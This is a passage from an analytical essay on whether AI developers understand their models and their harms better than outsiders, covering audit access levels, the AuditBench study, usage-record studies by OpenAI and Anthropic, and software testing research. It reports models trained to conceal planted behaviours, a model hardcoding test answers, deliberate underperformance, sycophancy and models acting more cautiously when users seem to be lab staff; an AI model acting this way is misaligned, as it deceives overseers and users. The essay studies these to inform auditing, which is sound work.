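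However, developers can have information without knowing what is in it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites two investigations that found previously overlooked hateful, sexual and child-abuse content in widely used training datasets. A team that trains a model on billions of pages hasn't read them and knows them by source and category.

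Developers also have to test for most of what matters about a model's behaviour, including whether it flatters, whether it invents facts, and whether it still has an ability they tried to remove. Casper and colleagues describe how harmful abilities that developers trained models not to use can resurface, either through a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the model's safeguards) or after a little further training on harmful examples. Asking the model why it did something doesn't settle the matter either, because a model's explanations tend not to match its actual reasoning. On questions like these, developers have to find out by testing, as Bob does, though they can run more tests and have better equipment.

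### Making, access and skill

The claim that developers know their systems best treats three separate advantages as one. The first is having made the system, which means they remember what they tried, what went wrong and why they chose as they did. The second is access, which lets them inspect the model, its training records and its earlier versions, and run experiments on them. The third is skill in training and studying models of this kind, whoever made them.

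A person or group can have access to a model, the skill to study it, or memories of making it without having the others. Steven Adler kept his memories and skill when he left OpenAI but lost his access. A university laboratory that downloads an open-weight model, whose internal numbers the developer has published, gets access to a system it did not make. A newly hired engineer may have access and skill on the first day but no memories of making the model.

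Outsiders can acquire some of these advantages more easily than others. A developer can give an auditor access, and an auditor can hire or train skilled staff, but nobody can hand over the experience of having made something. If developers' knowledge comes mostly from access, their advantage over outsiders depends partly on what they choose to share.

### What each kind of access adds

Casper and colleagues place grey-box access between black-box and white-box access. Grey-box access gives an examiner limited internal information, such as the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. They add "outside-the-box" access to information about how the developer built and deployed the system: code, data, documentation, and internal test results.

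They find several weaknesses in black-box testing. It can reveal failures but can't prove that a model has none, however many good answers the model gives. When a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, a black-box examiner can't tell whether the model has learned to refuse or a separate filter blocked the request. A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Black-box testing also gives little indication of how to fix the failures it finds. The main option is to train the model on the examples that went wrong, which may not fix the cause.

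White-box access allows stronger tests because an examiner can calculate which changes to a prompt will push the model towards failure, while a black-box examiner has to search by trial and error. Outsiders without white-box access to a closed model can sometimes work out attacks on an open model and then try them on the closed one. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from people who did this.

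Casper and colleagues also use sycophancy as an example. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model gives different answers to self-described conservatives and liberals. An auditor with black-box access can compare many pairs of answers and may still miss the pair that matters. White-box access lets the auditor check whether the model's internal activity distinguishes the two groups. If it doesn't, the model is very unlikely to pander to them. The check is less useful when the activity does distinguish them, because it can reflect a user's politics even when the model doesn't pander.

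Outside-the-box access, which includes records such as training plans, is probably the most valuable kind for design-level harms. The thumbs-up signal affected GPT-4o's internal numbers, but those numbers did not record that OpenAI had added it. An auditor reading the training plan could have seen the signal there and asked before launch whether people reward agreement. Casper and colleagues argue that such records help auditors trace a problem to its source and see whether the developer made a choice deliberately. Auditors can judge a repair by comparing the old version of a model with the new one.

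Their paper reviews other people's research and does not measure how much more an auditor finds with each kind of access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an informative audit needs. A model's outputs are direct evidence of how the system behaves, and black-box testing works whatever is inside the system and exposes less of the developer's confidential material. The paper leaves open when auditors need more access. The two positions are compatible, because auditors can often notice a harm with black-box access but usually need more to explain it.

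### A test with planted behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how much different tools help. The researchers, several of them at Anthropic, trained copies of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some copies flatter the user. Others try to make users emotionally attached to them, or give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

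The researchers planted each behaviour using either example conversations that displayed it or 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, using a weaker or a stronger method. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of the 14 behaviours, two planting methods and two concealment methods. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the models trained on documents admitted to the behaviour in response to about half of the test prompts before the concealment training, and about 2 per cent after the stronger method.

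This is the closest model training gets to the example of Alice's sugar, since the researchers knew exactly what they were trying to put in. They still had to run 50 scenarios on each model to check that it had learned the behaviour. They also warn that the original Llama may have had quirks that they did not remove, so an investigator could find a real problem that they had not planted.

The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set-up. Some of the results from Sheshadri and colleagues were as follows:

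| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Honesty steering, which alters the model's internal activity to encourage honest answers | 22.3% |
| Records of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Starting the model's replies for it, with prompts from a second AI model | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with prompts from a second AI model | 53.2% |
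| Having the model continue plain text, with prompts from a second AI model | 58.0% |

The three most successful tools were all black-box. Their success depended on the second AI model, which produced a wide variety of prompts. When the agent had to think of its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

White-box tools had mixed results. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. Honesty steering made results worse because the altered models often admitted to misbehaviour they did not have, so the agent followed false leads. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger concealment training, no tool of any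 kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

These results do not necessarily refute Casper and colleagues, because the winning tools require control over the raw text that a model receives, including the markers that show who is speaking. A chat window does not give that control, and a company can sell access to a model without allowing it. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

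None of the tools in the study gave the agent access to the training data, which a developer already has. This matters for the model that favours Anthropic's staff. White-box tools did not help the agent find this behaviour. But when the agent had the model write users' messages, it produced messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic, because it had learned from conversations with such people. The agent followed this up and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with weaker concealment training. Someone with the training data could have read such messages there directly.

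The study also shows how much finding a flaw depends on the investigator's skill. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. A white-box tool picked up internal activity related to programming competitions, an excellent clue, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that thinking of the right hypothesis is much harder than checking it. They expect more capable agents to use the tools better, and agents much more capable than Haiku 4.5 now exist. But they warn that a behaviour planted by narrow training may be easier to find than one that emerges from training as a whole, as GPT-4o's flattery did.

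### Looking inside models since 2024

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model and how that produces its behaviour. In 2024, Casper and colleagues wrote that researchers could not yet work out in detail how the most advanced models functioned. They added that people often judged interpretability tools by intuition, because few tests involved practical tasks.

The tools have since become easier for outsiders to use. Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal activity into features that people can label, such as "AI regulation", and researchers can now download ready-made autoencoders for Llama 3.3 70B. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's internal activity. AuditBench provides the kind of practical test that was missing in 2024.

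On that test, the new tools sometimes work very well. One group of models is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. On one of these models, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with sparse autoencoders and 14 with an activation oracle. But it found the behaviour in 15 runs with black-box tools, and across all the models, sparse autoencoders gave little benefit. So developers can now learn more from the inside of a model than they could in 2024, but access to the inside doesn't guarantee that they will understand it.

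One promising method favours developers because it requires versions of a model from before and after a round of training. A developer normally keeps the earlier version, while outsiders have it only if the developer has published or shared it. In an experiment that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, Minder and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent compare the internal activity of the two versions. The agent worked out the subject of the training much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

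### An outside team with everything except the staff

A thought experiment helps separate what developers know through access from what they know through having made the system. In it, all of a developer's employees leave overnight, and an equally skilled outside team takes over. The new team has every file, log, message, computer and version of the model, but can't speak to anyone who worked there. The next morning, users complain that the model has begun to flatter them.

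The team could do most of what the former staff would have done. It could look up what changed in the latest update, retrain the model without the new reward signal, and compare the results. In OpenAI's case, it would also have found the Slack channel where employees say staff discussed the sycophancy before launch.

The team would be slower, though, because logs are incomplete. They may record the weight engineers gave a reward signal, but not that someone tried a higher weight one weekend and disliked the result. The team would have to search through thousands of experiments without knowing which ones mattered. It would also lack the feel for the model's normal behaviour that let some of OpenAI's testers sense that something was off. It could develop that feel by using the earlier versions, but this would take time.

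There is some evidence that such practical knowledge matters. After METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped METR find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about METR's methods. It explained that getting a model to perform near its limits is difficult, "with most expertise residing within AI companies". Casper and colleagues, who quote this, agree that developers' engineers have "unique practical knowledge" of their models, but warn that an audit loses its independence if developers can influence it freely.

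Anthropic's remark is weaker support for premise 1 than it first appears. A developer has an interest in saying that examiners need its help, and METR had far less access than the imaginary team. Of the expertise Anthropic mentions, only the part about its own models comes from having made them. The expertise that resides "within AI companies" in general is mostly skill, which people take with them when they change jobs.

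If the departed staff had only a chat window, they would probably suspect the thumbs-up signal within an hour, but they could not confirm it. The outside team might take weeks to suspect it, but could then test it properly. Having made a system seems to help mainly by giving people good guesses about what has gone wrong. AuditBench's agents often failed for lack of the right guess, so this is a real advantage, but it is much narrower than knowing how the system works.

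This knowledge also belongs to particular people more than to the company. Developers regularly try to recruit one another's researchers, and each departure takes away a little of what a company knows that an outside team doesn't. If the engineers who trained a model have all left by the time a harm comes to light, the company still has the files but knows only what they wrote down about their reasons.

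## Whether developers can see the harm their systems do

AI developers can understand how a model works without knowing what years of using it do to a person, just as a drug company can know exactly how a medicine acts on a cell without knowing what ten years of taking it does to a patient. Unlike drug companies, though, developers can search millions of conversations for signs of harm, because conversations with systems like ChatGPT or Claude pass through computers the developer controls. A user sees only their own conversations, and an outside researcher usually sees none. How far premise 2 holds depends on what these conversations show about people's lives.

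### Harm that builds up over months

Some harms build up too slowly for the person suffering them to notice. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, describes a person prone to delusions whose chatbot confirms those delusions for weeks, and an isolated person whose dependence on a chatbot damages their other relationships. None of the replies has to look alarming on its own. Lange argues that a user reading one exchange at a time can easily miss a change that takes months, while the developer could detect it by looking across many users.

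Suppose 3 in every 100 regular users fall out with a close friend each month, and a new version of the model raises this to 4. Nobody who lost a friend could tell whether the chatbot contributed. But if the developer gave the new version to 100,000 randomly chosen users and left another 100,000 with the old one, it would expect about 4,000 broken friendships a month in the first group and 3,000 in the second, a difference far too big to be chance. Developers already run A/B tests like this to find out which version people like. Only the company that runs the service can run such a test, though it would learn about the friendships only if users mentioned them or it asked.

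Lange concludes that developers have a duty to look for harm their systems do. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who makes decisions on behalf of a person who can't easily protect their own interests. Lange argues that a company becomes one when it designs an assistant for people to rely on over weeks and months. A fiduciary that fails to learn what it could have learned has already done wrong, even if it could not have prevented the harm. If a company says that monitoring for harm costs too much, Lange would have it submit that claim to reviewers who have no commercial ties to it, can see its data and cost estimates, and are free to publish what they find.

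This argument is about what developers owe their users, and it includes no data on what developers actually do. If anything, it is a reason not to take premise 2 for granted, because a duty to examine the evidence is worth stating only if a company can have that evidence and never examine it.

The advantage of seeing users' conversations belongs to whoever runs the service, who may not have trained the model. When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer does not receive their conversations. The case for developers is therefore strongest for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train models and also run the chatbots people use.

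### What usage records show

In October 2025, six months after it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI published estimates of how many people show signs of serious distress while using ChatGPT. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and the same share show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

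These shares are small, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million. At that size, about 560,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.2 million would show signs of suicidal planning. Someone with access only to a chat window could not have produced these estimates.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the figures a great deal, because the conversations it is looking for are so rare. Suppose 7 in every 10,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds six of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users will report about 16 cases instead of 7, and about ten of those will be false alarms. These error rates are invented, but any search for rare events has this problem.

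OpenAI's estimates describe users in a single week, so they also don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Some people in any large population are psychotic or suicidal, and ChatGPT may have helped some of them. To find out whether it makes people worse, OpenAI would have to follow users over time or compare those who had different versions of the model.

OpenAI also used its records to check whether a fix had worked. After retraining GPT-5 to handle these conversations better, it estimated that unsatisfactory replies had become about 65 per cent less common in live conversations about mental health and self-harm, and about 80 per cent less common where users seemed emotionally reliant on ChatGPT. An outsider could have tested the new model with invented conversations but could not have measured the change among real users. However, OpenAI was measuring whether replies followed its own guidelines,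 which does not show whether users were any less lonely.

Anthropic's study came closer to measuring harm, because it examined both what the chatbot told people and the state they were in. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic and two elsewhere, studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment, in which a conversation leaves people with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their own values. A transcript rarely shows someone's deeper values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. For example, Claude might confirm a delusion, declare a user's partner "toxic", or write every message in a courtship.

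A small AI model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. When the researchers compared its ratings with human ones, more than 95 per cent were within one step. The first model was less reliable, since it discarded about a tenth of the relevant conversations. To protect users' privacy, the researchers worked from AI-written summaries of groups of similar conversations.

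About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. In the conversations that distorted reality, Claude agreed with what the user already believed far more often than it invented falsehoods. In some of the worst cases, it answered stories of persecution with words like "CONFIRMED".

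Sharma and colleagues also found signs that some of the harm had happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018 per cent they appeared to have acted against their own values. Some people sent messages that Claude had drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me". But most of those who had acted on false beliefs still held them, so a company that waited for complaints would not have heard from them.

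User ratings would have been even more misleading. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. OpenAI had added this kind of feedback to GPT-4o's training. A developer that judged its chatbot by these ratings would have counted some of these conversations as successes.

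The researchers then asked whether Anthropic's own training rewarded such replies. They tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people will prefer and can supply a reward signal in training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and had the preference model choose among the answers. Its choices were about as likely to be disempowering as answers picked at random, so this reward signal neither strongly encouraged the problem nor corrected it. This is the best evidence for premise 2, because the researchers could test a part of the design that outsiders could not and compare the results with what they saw in real conversations.

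### What the records leave out

Neither company published a study that followed people for months. Sharma and colleagues explain that privacy restrictions limited them to single conversations. Someone who talks to Claude every night for three months would appear in such data as about 90 separate conversations, each of which might look mild. Lange's case for developers depends on their ability to see such slow change, which the Anthropic study could not detect.

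Anthropic also keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so to study a whole year, the researchers had to use conversations that users had rated, which the company keeps for longer. The share of these conversations with signs of disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic had released two new models shortly before, but the rise was gradual, and even with access to the company's records, the researchers could not tell whether the models had caused it. The mix of people leaving ratings might have changed, or users might have become more willing to confide in Claude.

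A company could remove some of these limits, and make premise 2 truer than it is now, by storing conversations for longer and linking those from the same person. It would then hold a detailed record of millions of people's troubles, which some users might not want. Lange acknowledges that a developer which watches its users closely enough to protect them also gains power over them.

Other harms would be missing from even the fullest records. Someone who loses their savings by following a chatbot's bad advice may never tell the chatbot. Many of the people an AI system harms have never used it. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University gives the example of fake sexual images of real women. The developer's records may contain a satisfied customer's request and the resulting picture, but no complaint from the woman in it, who has no account. The organisations most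 likely to know about her are charities such as StopNCII.org, which works with victims and maintains a database that companies can use to identify abusive images.

The essay uses this example to argue more generally that AI risks are "sociotechnical", meaning they come from how a system interacts with people, organisations and laws. It compares AI models to the levees that failed in Hurricane Katrina. The authorities responded with a $14.5 billion flood-control system, but run-down public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths. An expert on levees would therefore have understood only part of the disaster. The essay argues that the expertise needed to reduce AI harms likewise often lies outside the companies that build the models.

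This is a strong objection to relying on developers alone, and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay presents it that way. The essay accepts that managing AI risks requires developers' expertise and resources, a point it associates with Coglianese and Crum among others, but it denies that expertise and resources are enough.

The objection weakens premise 2 more for some harms than for others. People tell companion chatbots about their sleep, their marriages and their fears, so the service's records contain a good deal of information about its effects. An image generator's records contain almost nothing about the people in the images. The algorithm that ranked US patients for extra care is closer to the image generator. Its cost predictions could have looked accurate while Black patients went without care, and finding the harm required information about how sick the patients were.

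### Deciding what to look for

Developers can also have the right records but not know what to search for. Before OpenAI could count conversations that showed signs of mania or emotional reliance, its staff had to write detailed guides to what these look like and how a chatbot should respond. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians helped. Even when clinicians rated the same replies, they agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

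OpenAI took a long time to recognise what it lacked and obtain it, though a defender of developers could fairly say that it did. The company added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models only with this announcement, when people had been confiding in ChatGPT for almost three years.

AI researchers had trouble anticipating harm even before chatbots were widely used. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began asking researchers to describe the possible harmful consequences of their work. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) read the statements in 35 of the papers for *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*. Some researchers thought of harm only as war or mass disaster, or as anything that might obstruct the technology's adoption. Others blamed future misuse by engineers, or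 said their work was too theoretical to hurt anyone. A few did better by admitting their uncertainty or naming particular groups who might lose out, such as people paid to label data.

Boyarskaya and colleagues, two of whom worked at Microsoft, give an example of how wrong predictions about a technology's use can be. Researchers built tools to judge whether a product review was favourable, and people later used similar tools to predict suicidal intent. Boyarskaya and colleagues also cite a dilemma that David Collingridge described in the early 1980s. Nobody can foresee what a technology will do to society while it is new and easy to change, and by the time its effects are clear, changing it is slow and expensive.

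This sample is small and old, and the statements came from researchers describing techniques rather than companies describing products. Developers today need less imagination because they can watch what happens after release. Collingridge's dilemma is also less severe for a chatbot than for a motorway, since OpenAI could replace GPT-4o's faulty update within days. But a search of usage records still tends to find the harms its designers thought to look for, so it helps if the method can also detect patterns they did not expect. Sharma and colleagues looked for users who treated Claude as their master and also found, without looking for them, users who made Claude call *them* "Master".

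Developers may also see slightly different behaviour from their models than customers do. Transluce, a non-profit AI research laboratory, reported in August 2026 that models answer more cautiously when the user appears to work at an AI lab. An employee who mentions their job while testing a model may therefore get a somewhat more careful answer than a member of the public would. The average effect was small, so it can't explain why a company would miss a serious problem. Examining ordinary users' conversations is a useful check for such differences.

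### What developers and outsiders publish

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that developers usually don't publish the most about their systems' effects. One might expect them to if they saw those effects better than anyone else. The study covered 186 reports that developers issued when they released a model, and 248 sources that appeared later. Third parties produced 211 of the later sources and developers produced 17. In the other 20, developers tested their own models alongside their competitors'.

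The researchers scored how much detail each source gave on seven kinds of social impact. A source got 0 if it reported no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation, and 3 if readers could understand how the evaluators reached their results. For environmental and financial costs, technical details that let readers estimate the cost were enough for a 1.

The table below gives their figures for how many release reports covered each subject and how many results third parties published, counting a separate result for each model tested. Google's release reports had the highest average score of any developer's, and the last two columns compare their detail with that of third-party results about Google's models.

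| Kind of impact | Release reports covering it | Third-party results | Google's average score | Third parties' average score on Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 465 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Harmful or culturally sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Worse performance for some groups | 35% | 386 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Environmental costs | 41% | 154 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Privacy | 17% | 162 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
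| Financial costs | 46% | 164 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 8% | 0 | 0.7 | No results |

Outsiders published most about harmful content, bias and unequal performance, which anyone can study by giving a system many inputs and comparing the outputs, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with commercial face-analysis products in *Gender Shades* (2018). They studied US models most, followed by Chinese ones. They also tend to study famous models, so a harm in a little-known model may go unexamined by anyone except its developer.

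Half of the release reports gave no evaluation of harmful content, and two-thirds gave none of bias. These coverage figures are a better guide than the average scores for detail, which were 0.77 for developers' reports and 2.64 for third-party results across all subjects. Comparing the averages is unfair to developers because a release report that omits privacy scores zero for privacy, while a university laboratory that has never studied privacy adds no zero to the third-party average.

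Outsiders had far more trouble with subjects that depend on the developer's own records. Reuel and colleagues point out that only developers can give authoritative information about where their training data came from, what their computing cost, and who labelled the data and under what conditions. Third parties published nothing on labour and could say little about financial costs. Developers can also lack some of this information. An employee of one company told the researchers that some computing providers won't disclose where their data centres are, which makes it hard to work out the environmental impact of the electricity.

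Developers used to publish much more about some of these subjects. Release reports averaged 2.25 out of 3 for their coverage of environmental impact in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 in the same quarter of 2025. Meta published detailed bias results for its early Llama models but mentioned bias only vaguely for its most recent release. Companies are unlikely to have lost the ability to measure these things, so the decline probably reflects a change in what they chose to measure or publish.

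Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people about the gaps, seven of whom worked for companies or non-profits in the field and three for universities or a civil society group. One company employee said that bias gets reasonable attention but is "not a priority right now", and that evaluations often run only when they help sell the product, affect business measures or satisfy a regulator. Another interviewee said that harmful content is easier to define than most social impacts, and a third said that designing a new kind of evaluation takes a great deal of time. A non-profit employee said there were not enough researchers to do the work. Interviewees also mentioned companies' fear for their reputations, which affects what they study and publish.

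Companies' research papers also favour problems they can study before release. Strauss and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, analysed 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five large developers and six US universities. They found that corporate research increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release and gave less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. It also neglected persuasive and addictive features, which are among the most likely causes of design-level harm in a companion chatbot.

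The figures from Reuel and colleagues don't show that outsiders would be better at finding that sort of harm. Their seven categories cover what evaluators can learn about a model before anyone builds a product with it, and leave out effects on people such as misplaced trust. Outsiders did best where they could find a problem by sending prompts. They would need usage records or a long study of users to discover that a chatbot is slowly cutting people off from their friends.

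What companies publish is also a poor guide to what they know. The same employee who said bias was not a priority said that harmful content gets "very intensive evaluation" at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. Yet on that subject OpenAI's release reports averaged 1.29 out of 3 and Anthropic's 1.33, not much better than a vague mention. Companies also sometimes publish results late, as OpenAI did with fairness results for GPT-3.5, which came out a year and a half after the model. When a release report gives no results on privacy, readers can't tell whether the company never tested for leaks of personal data or tested but didn't publish the results.

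## How well people find faults in their own work: software and safety engineering

The software engineer Glenford Myers wrote in 1979 that programmers should avoid testing their own programs, and that organisations should not test theirs either. If he was right, a developer could keep full records of what its system does to people and still not see the system's faults. That would count against premise 3, that developers can recognise faults in their own work. Software and safety engineers have argued about Myers's rule for nearly fifty years, and some have counted the faults that different people find.

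### Why programmers might miss their own mistakes

Purdue University's *The Art of Software Testing*, lecture notes on the book in which Myers stated his rule, gives two of his reasons. Programmers know what their code is supposed to do, so they may not notice when it does something else, and they don't really want to find errors in it. Myers wanted testers to write down the expected result before running a test, because otherwise they may accept a plausible but wrong answer, a case of "the eye seeing what it wants to see".

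Another reason is that a programmer who has misunderstood the task will probably carry the misunderstanding into the tests. Suppose a shop wants to give a discount on orders of £100 or more, but the programmer thinks the discount is only for orders over £100. The program charges full price for an order of exactly £100. The programmer also writes the test with full price as the correct result, so the program passes.

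A company can reduce people's reluctance to find faults by rewarding them for it, but a reward won't help programmers who don't know they have misunderstood something. Of the three reasons, misunderstanding is the most worrying for design-level harms, because a developer that confuses what users approve of with what benefits them will test for approval.

Myers compared testing your own program to proofreading your own writing. In slides for a software quality course at the University of Auckland (2015), a lecturer replies by asking whether good writers don't revise their work a few times before showing it to anyone. The Register's *Rules of Thumb (sometimes) considered harmful* (2005) objects on more practical grounds that if programmers never test their own work, specialist testers spend their time on silly errors and may run out of time before they reach the complicated ones. Both objections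 are reasonable, but they only show that authors should check their work before others do. Myers's reasons are mainly reasons for someone else to check it afterwards.

### What researchers have measured

The evidence for the rule is weaker than its fame suggests. In 1978 Myers had 59 experienced professionals look for errors in a small program. Having two people search separately and then pool what they found was among the most effective methods. This is good evidence for having a second searcher, but it doesn't show that programmers are worse than other people at finding errors in their own programs, because Myers did not compare the two groups.

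Engineers call a formal version of the second search independent verification and validation. Verification means checking that a product matches its specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need. NASA has run such a programme since 1993. Engineers distinguish three kinds of independence. Reviewers have technical independence if they work out the problem for themselves, without borrowing the builders' assumptions. They have managerial independence if they don't answer to the builders' managers, and financial independence if the builders don't control their budget. A consultant whom the builders hire might have a fresh view of the problem but no financial independence.

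Arthur and colleagues (1999) compared software development with and without independent reviewers, and reported that the reviewers helped to catch faults earlier. However, their experiment was small, and a project with reviewers also has more people looking for faults, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit came from the reviewers' independence rather than the extra work.

*Who Tested My Software?* (Mäntylä, Itkonen and Iivonen, 2012) examined the fault databases of three medium-sized companies that made software for engineering businesses. Faults that developers reported were the most likely to get fixed and those that specialist testers reported were the least likely, which may seem to favour developers. At one company, staff fixed 78 per cent of the faults that developers reported and 58 per cent of those that its testers reported. At another, the figures were 57 per cent for developers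 and 36 per cent for two outside testing consultants. The third company had no specialist testers. Developers also repaired many faults while programming without entering them in the databases.

However, the share of reports a company acts on does not measure how well people find faults. Managers said specialist testers reported large numbers of faults, some of which hardly mattered to users. But some developers used the database as a to-do list, and at two of the companies developers themselves repaired between a fifth and a quarter of the faults they had reported. Developers can also often see how to fix a fault when they report it, which makes a repair more likely regardless of the fault's importance.

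The study's most useful evidence about design comes from staff who were neither developers nor testers. All three companies had seen features that worked as intended but did not suit how customers worked. At two of them, sales staff and consultants found many faults while preparing to demonstrate a new version, because they had to use it as a customer would. One company started asking colleagues who stood in for customers to demonstrate the product to its developers, which made it harder for developers to hide problems than when they gave the demonstration themselves. A company can evidently get some of the benefit of Myers's rule by using employees who did not build the product but know its users.

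### Twenty-seven programs and some of the same mistakes

Having someone else search for faults helps less if that person tends to make the same mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Engineers had hoped so, because some were building safety-critical systems by N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority's output. If each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, any two versions will fail together on only one input in a million.

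Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of another program that had already undergone several million tests.

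Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right 99 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply about 126 such inputs. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once. Students at different universities also made the same mistakes, since all the shared faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

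Some of the faults found in only one program were simple slips. One student typed "i" instead of "j", which made the program fail 1,297 times. The shared faults were generally more obscure. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. Several students forgot one of the ways three points could be arranged when checking whether they lay on a straight line. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs.

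Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people get them wrong in the same way. They also suggest that compilers and ordinary tests may catch more of the slips and leave the shared misconceptions. Both explanations give reason to doubt that a second team will catch design-level harms, which more often come from a mistaken assumption than from a typing error. An auditor who learned machine learning from the same textbooks as the developer's staff may well accept the same assumption.

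Most of the students who estimated the reliability of their own programs guessed too low, which is one result in makers' favour. They had missed particular faults, but they were not overconfident about their work as a whole.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing some critics of misstating what they had done. The experiment covered one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the students had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson concluded only that separate versions may be less reliable together than the theory predicts, not that they are useless. Butler and Finelli went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that when software must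 almost never fail, experiments cannot establish that separate versions fail independently.

The question has become practical again because AI has made programs much easier to write. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun using language models to create many versions from one specification. If the same model writes them all, they might have even more mistakes in common than the students' programs did. People searching for faults may also overlook the same ones if they all use the same AI model.

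### What outsiders find in browsers and in PHP

For decades, browser makers have paid outsiders to find security faults through schemes called bug bounties. In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013) examined three years of payments for Chrome and Firefox. Outsiders who received bounties found 28 per cent of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24 per cent of those in Firefox's. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 of these vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,200 each. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, paid about $570,000 for 190, or roughly $3,000 each.

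SecurityWeek reports that the researchers estimated bounties to be two to hundreds of times more cost-effective than hiring experts. This is partly because a company pays bounty hunters only when they find something, so they bear the cost of unsuccessful searches, whereas an employee is paid even for a month in which they find nothing. Most people who received a bounty had received only one, and few could have made a living from bounties.

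Outsiders' share is larger in later data. For *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) collected every valid security report they could from the two browsers' public records, up to September 2022. Outsiders made 48 per cent of the 25,358 reports for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and 30 per cent of the 6,066 for Firefox. These figures count reports, including duplicates, so they aren't directly comparable with those from 2013.

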